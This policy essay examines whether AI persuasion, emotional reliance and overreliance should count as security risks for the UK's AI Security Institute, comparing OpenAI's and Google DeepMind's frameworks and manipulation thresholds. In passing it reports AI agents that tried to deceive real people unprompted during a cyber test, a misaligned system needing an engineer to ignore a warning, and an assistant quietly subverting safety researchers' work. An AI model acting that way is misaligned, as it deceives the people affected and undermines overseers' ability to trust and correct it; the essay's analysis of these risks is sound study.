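AISI's agenda gives no figure for severe harm, but OpenAI has set one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains when the company will hold back a model until it has safeguards, counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written a year later to meet new laws, sets a lower bar and includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

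Harm from persuasion is usually spread across many incidents. If a chatbot helped a thousand fraudsters steal $1 million each, the losses would reach $1 billion, but no single theft would come close. A foreign government that swung a close election would do great damage that nobody could measure in deaths or dollars. Political persuasion therefore fits the national security part of AISI's criterion better than the part about severe harm. So do the cases in AISI's December 2026 review, in which state-linked groups and extremists used AI for infiltration and recruitment.

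The reverse is true of emotional reliance. If AISI's survey is right, roughly two million British adults use AI for comfort or company every day. If one in 10,000 of them came to serious harm because of it, that would be 200 people. I invented that rate, but AISI's trials are too small to rule it out, since researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of including one such case. Emotional reliance could therefore harm many people, some of them severely, but it is hard to see it as a threat to national security unless a hostile state ran the companion app. AISI therefore has a case for studying the subject if it means "or", but little reason to do so if it means "and".

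Overreliance on AI in critical sectors could do the most damage at once. If ten hospitals used the same model to decide which patients to see first, a fault in it would affect all ten at the same time, rather than just one as it would if each used a different system. A similar failure in payments or electricity would clearly be a matter of national security. There is much less evidence for this risk than for persuasion, though, because AISI has so far counted financial tools for AI agents but has not measured how often they fail or what happens when they do.

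One objection to treating influence as a security risk is that its harms are gradual and reversible. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or cannot feasibly put it right. A change of opinion usually fits neither description. In AISI's contest with expert persuaders, about 86% of the AI's effect had faded after a typical gap of ten months.

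But people can act on an opinion before it fades. Voters can't take back a ballot if they change their minds, and a pensioner who has sent their savings to a scammer is unlikely to get the money back. Slow harm can also be hard to undo. If people gradually stopped believing anything they read online, a government couldn't fix that by withdrawing one model. The objection is a good reason to worry less about a ten-point shift on rail policy than about help with a nerve agent, but it doesn't justify ignoring persuasion that ends in a payment, a vote or a stolen password.

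### What the most advanced models add

Persuasion and emotional reliance less clearly meet the requirement that the most advanced AI should make the risk worse. In AISI's 2025 experiments, a small open-weight model was about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a reward model chose its replies. Testing new frontier models before release does not reduce the risk from a model that people have already downloaded.

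Hacking ability seems to jump more sharply between models than persuasion does. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through AISI's Zero Energy network, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run. In the 2025 persuasion study, the biggest improvement between two versions of one model was from 8.6 points to 11.8. That is a large gain, but someone with the older version could already do much of what the newer one does.

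A reasonable reply to this objection is that open models also catch up in other fields. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) cited outside estimates that they were four to eight months behind closed ones. If such a short lead disqualified a risk from study, AISI would have to stop studying hacking too. Tests of frontier models show what will soon be widely available, which is useful to know even if nobody can prevent it. Advanced models may also make persuasion more dangerous in ways that a ten-minute chat doesn't measure, for example by researching a target, running hundreds of conversations at once and remembering all of them.

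The reply is a better argument for research than for restrictions. Measuring persuasion in frontier models gives governments some warning, but keeping one such model off the market would do little to stop a propagandist who could use an open model from last year.

The case for treating emotional reliance as a frontier security risk is weaker still. AISI found signs of attachment with a version of Llama 3.1, which was far from the frontier by the time the results came out. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than the warmest setting, and any company can make an ordinary model friendly. AISI hasn't shown that more capable models create more reliance, though they might be better company.

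More advanced models can make overreliance worse even though they make fewer mistakes. A benefits office might make 100,000 decisions with a model that is wrong 1% of the time. If staff check every decision and catch 95% of the 1,000 errors, 50 get through. If the office then buys a model that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, and staff come to trust it and stop checking, all 100 of its errors get through, so twice as many people receive a wrong decision. Whether this happens in practice depends on how quickly people stop checking, and AISI planned to study this kind of behaviour through its work on societal resilience.

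### Whether this is a job for a government laboratory

Other organisations can study influence too. Political scientists at Columbia and Yale ran the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, and Google DeepMind has run its own trials. But AISI sells no chatbot, can test some models before release and works with parts of the state that know what hostile groups are doing. It lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among its partners. These advantages are considerable for research on fraud, infiltration and foreign propaganda, but smaller for loneliness, which universities and health researchers have studied for decades.

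Britain also has regulators for many of these harms. Ofcom covers online safety, the Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, and the Electoral Commission oversees campaign finance. On this view, chatbots that trick customers are a matter for the consumer regulator and those that campaign in secret are a matter for the electoral one, so a security institute isn't needed for either.

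The existence of regulators would be a stronger objection if AISI were trying to regulate, but it has no power to fine a company or withdraw a product. It can tell regulators how large an effect is and how it works, which they need to know before they write a rule. It would be wasteful for each regulator to set up its own laboratory for AI persuasion. The objection is therefore about who should act on AISI's findings. It is stronger for emotional reliance, where the likely remedies, such as limits on what companion apps may do to keep people talking, are ordinary consumer protection.

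Political speech is a harder problem because persuasion is lawful and democracy depends on it. A government body that studies how well a chatbot argues about immigration, and then suggests that its developer change it, could influence which arguments the public hears. The danger would be greatest if the government of the day had a strong interest in the outcome of the debate.

AISI can avoid most of this objection while it is only measuring, but remedies are more difficult. A rule that models must not pretend to be human applies equally to every party, but a rule against misleading claims requires someone to decide what is misleading, and a rule that models be less persuasive on "sensitive" subjects requires someone to choose the subjects. So the objection rules out some of the things a government might want to do with AISI's results, but not the experiments themselves.

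### Influence as one step in an attack

The best argument for including influence is that many other threats depend at some point on an AI system getting a person to do something. This argument doesn't rely on harm to elections or on loneliness. Gausen calls influence "foundational" for this reason, and gives loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as examples. A thief may need an employee to share a password, and a system acting against its operators may need an engineer to ignore a warning.

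An attacker who needs one person differs from a campaigner who needs thousands. Suppose a company has 50 employees, any of whom could let an attacker in, and a deceptive message works on each of them 1% of the time. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is:

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

If a better model raises the success rate to 3%, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.97^50 = 78%

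Nearly everyone resists in both cases, but the attacker still gets in most of the time with the better model. Researchers who looked at average effects might conclude that this model is a poor manipulator. The harm also remains after the effect of persuasion fades, because an employee who regrets handing over the data the next morning can't get it back.

AISI no longer has to rely only on hypothetical cases. Its *Incident Report* describes AI agents that tried to deceive real people during a cyber test in July 2026, although nobody had told them to.

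OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion as a danger of its own, but it evidently still treats influence as part of other dangers. It studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyberattack without human direction, and counts "successful social engineering attacks when needed" as part of it. It also studies whether a model can undermine its safeguards, including by deception.

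That may be a sensible division, because Gausen's argument doesn't support all of AISI's research on influence equally. It strongly supports tests of impersonation, deception and pressure on staff. It gives less support to an experiment in which volunteers discuss net zero, since changing a stranger's view of a policy may take different skills from getting an accountant to approve a payment. Its support for work on relationships is somewhere in between. Romance scams depend on attachment, but AISI hasn't tested whether attachment to a chatbot makes people more likely to hand over money or secrets.

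### What the security label leaves out

A third position is that the institute's scope has become too narrow. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and dropped bias from its scope, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those who objected. People who share this concern think a harm shouldn't have to be a security risk before the government studies it. They can hold this view and still accept that influence is a security risk.

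AISI's own criteria make the omission of bias look less obviously justified than ministers suggested. If employers, banks and public services all used the same biased model, the harm could be widespread, affecting millions of people, and severe for those who couldn't get a job or a loan. It would also be hard to notice, since each person would see only their own rejection. AISI has continued to study emotional reliance, which is no closer to national security than bias is.

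Supporters of the narrower scope can reply that an institute that takes on too many subjects will study them poorly, and that other parts of government deal with discrimination. Bias also doesn't clearly get worse as models become more capable. Some biases may shrink with better training, while others may only become harder to detect. These points are reasonable, but emotional reliance doesn't clearly get worse with capability either, since AISI's evidence for it came from an older model.

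To be consistent, AISI could limit itself to influence that serves an attack, which would exclude most of its research on companionship as well as bias. It could instead study any widespread harm that AI makes worse, but it would then need a better reason for leaving bias out. Its present scope lies between the two. This compromise is defensible on grounds of expertise, because the same team can study persuasion and attachment with the same methods, but it doesn't follow from the criteria.

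### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU draw the line

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, after measuring it for some time. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels in the same update.

The company wrote that risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations. It also pointed to its support for content provenance, which means attaching a record of origin to an image or video. Such a record could help someone spot a fake video, but it would do very little for someone in a private conversation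 with a chatbot, who already knows where the words come from.

OpenAI didn't explain which of its five criteria persuasion fails. The table applies each of them, using the evidence from earlier experiments.

| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Met for fraud and social engineering, less clear for elections |
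| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Partly met, since trials measure opinions better than consequences |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, except as a step in a larger attack |
| Net new | An outcome that was impossible with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Partly met, since propaganda is old but cheap personal conversation is new |
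| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or can't put right | Not met by most changes of opinion, but met by some actions |

By these standards, the decision was reasonable for political persuasion, mostly because OpenAI's threshold for severity is so high. It is harder to see why OpenAI didn't at least make persuasion one of its "research categories", which are for capabilities that don't meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks there. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

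Regulation then brought the subject back. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. OpenAI seems to have included it because of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based a sample safety framework mainly on that code, and the sample has the same four main risks.

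OpenAI has done less about manipulation than about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each of those risks but none for manipulation, and it doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be. It prefers to monitor how people use a model after release, because it thinks testing before release is a poor way to deal with influence operations. OpenAI (2026) also says that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach. So the company now recognises manipulation as a systemic risk for legal purposes but hasn't decided what level of it would be unacceptable.

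Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by announcing a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could create a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

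Google DeepMind recommends protecting a model that reaches this point against theft as strongly as one that reaches its levels for cyberattacks or weapons. It chose moderate security over anything more expensive because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI uses slowness as one of its reasons for excluding a risk altogether.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels to its framework for models that could do significant but not severe damage. These levels cover weapons and misaligned AI but not manipulation. The framework also lets the company consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since a new release would then add little risk. If small open-weight models are nearly as persuasive as the best closed ones, the company could use that reasoning to justify almost any release.

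Neither company gives emotional reliance its own level. OpenAI studies it outside the Preparedness Framework, as part of its work on emotional wellbeing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers one kind of overreliance, in which researchers who depend on AI to build and study new AI could miss a flawed assistant quietly subverting their work. This concern is much narrower than AISI's, which extends to hospitals, banks and the job market.

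### Why a persuasion threshold is hard to set

A threshold for help with weapons can describe a recognisable event. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. Researchers can approximate this with trials like AISI's, which asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols.

With persuasion, researchers get a number of points on an opinion scale, and no particular number marks the start of severe harm. In the invented referendum about the high street, the same 10-point effect changed 50 votes in one case and 1,200 in the other, because reach and competition were different. A rough formula shows the problem:

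expected harm = people reached × chance that each one acts × harm from each act

A persuasion trial helps researchers estimate how likely a model is to persuade someone. The total harm also depends on who uses the model, how many people they can contact and what they ask for. The harm from weapons depends on similar factors, but a single success could be catastrophic, so a model that makes success possible is dangerous even if very few people try. For most forms of persuasion, the harm from one success is small and the number of people reached matters much more, which a company can't discover by testing the model.

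Persuasiveness also varies by subject. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports on nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some studies, a model tried to influence simulated investments, and in others, people's preferences for dietary supplements. The model was least effective on health, and success in one field didn't predict success in another. A company therefore can't give a model one manipulation score and compare it with a limit. It needs a separate trial for each kind of decision it is worried about, and it may choose the wrong kinds to test.

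It is also unclear what researchers should compare a model with. Google DeepMind defines the extra harm relative to a world without generative AI. In its tests, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than the non-AI baseline, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The model stayed below the alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning that the critical level may be near.

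Both comparisons have drawbacks. Models may beat the non-AI baseline for years without causing severe harm, so beating it is weak evidence of severe risk. Comparing each model with the last one can miss slow progress. Suppose five successive models are each 2 points more persuasive than the one before, and a trial can detect only differences of 3 points or more. None would look significantly different from its predecessor, but the fifth would be 10 points more persuasive than the model before the first. A fixed limit avoids this problem, though someone still has to choose the number.

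A measure of influence can also penalise honest models. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory has a large effect on belief. King separates this kind of persuasion from manipulation, and Google DeepMind's researchers accordingly measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether it changes what people think or do. They found that models used the tactics most when explicitly told to.

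In its risk assessments, Google DeepMind distinguishes process harms, which come from bypassing someone's reasoning, from outcome harms, such as lost money or damage to democracy. It sets its threshold by outcomes, which keeps the focus on severe harm. But a model that constantly manipulated people into trivial purchases would never reach that threshold, however much it eroded their autonomy. AISI's concern about autonomy is closer to a process harm, so the two organisations could disagree about whether the same conversation was harmful.

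Researchers also can't safely test the worst cases. They can let a model attack a simulated network without harming a real company, but no simulated person can stand in for someone in despair or under the influence of a cult. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more vulnerable.

The contrast with weapons is easy to exaggerate, however. Google DeepMind admits that its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are "highly uncertain" because there is little past data. At first it couldn't rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached its critical level for weapons, and it took later analysis to resolve the question. Thresholds for hacking have firmer support. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and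 asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could take over.

Researchers could try the same with influence by dividing a large fraud or a successful infiltration into steps, such as finding a target, gaining trust and asking for money, and estimating how much cheaper AI makes each one. This would work better for crime than for elections, because investigators can often establish how a fraud succeeded, but nobody can say with much confidence why a country voted as it did.

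### What safeguards would follow

If influence counts as a security risk mainly because it is a step in other attacks, the most useful safeguards may have little to do with the model. In the example of the company with 50 employees, suppose that any sensitive request also needs approval from a supervisor, whom the attacker can fool 3% of the time. The chance that a given request gets past both people is 0.09%, and the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

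1 − (1 − 0.0009)^50 = 4.4%

That is down from 78%. The calculation optimistically assumes that the supervisor judges every request independently, but someone who has been fooled once may be easier to fool again. Still, a rule that no single person can approve a payment or a change to important software also protects against human fraudsters, and it works whichever model the attacker uses.

Companies can do more about models they run themselves. Google DeepMind's list of measures for dangerous capabilities includes training a model to refuse, monitoring accounts, verifying users and rewarding people who find weaknesses. Monitoring suits influence operations particularly well, because a persuasive message may look innocent until linked accounts produce a thousand like it. But monitoring also means companies read or automatically scan more private conversations, so a government that asks for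 it should be able to show that the threat is serious.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is less useful against persuasion than against weapons or hacking. Propagandists have little reason to steal a frontier model if a free one works nearly as well. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them, and for persuasion that would have to include the developers of open-weight models.

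Some of the experiments suggest milder measures. Limiting an AI's speed and message length removed its lead over champion debaters. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect, and instructing a model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A platform could slow down accounts that message many strangers, or require them to disclose that they are automated, without judging anyone's politics. Accuracy rules need more care, for the same reasons that political speech is a difficult subject for a government body.

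Emotional reliance needs different measures, and most of them don't require the authority of a security institute. A company could test a warmer personality over several weeks before releasing it, instead of relying on ratings of single conversations. It could also warn users well before it changes or shuts down a companion. To address overreliance in critical sectors, a hospital or bank could keep a second system ready and regularly check a sample of the model's decisions, even when the model seems to have stopped making mistakes.
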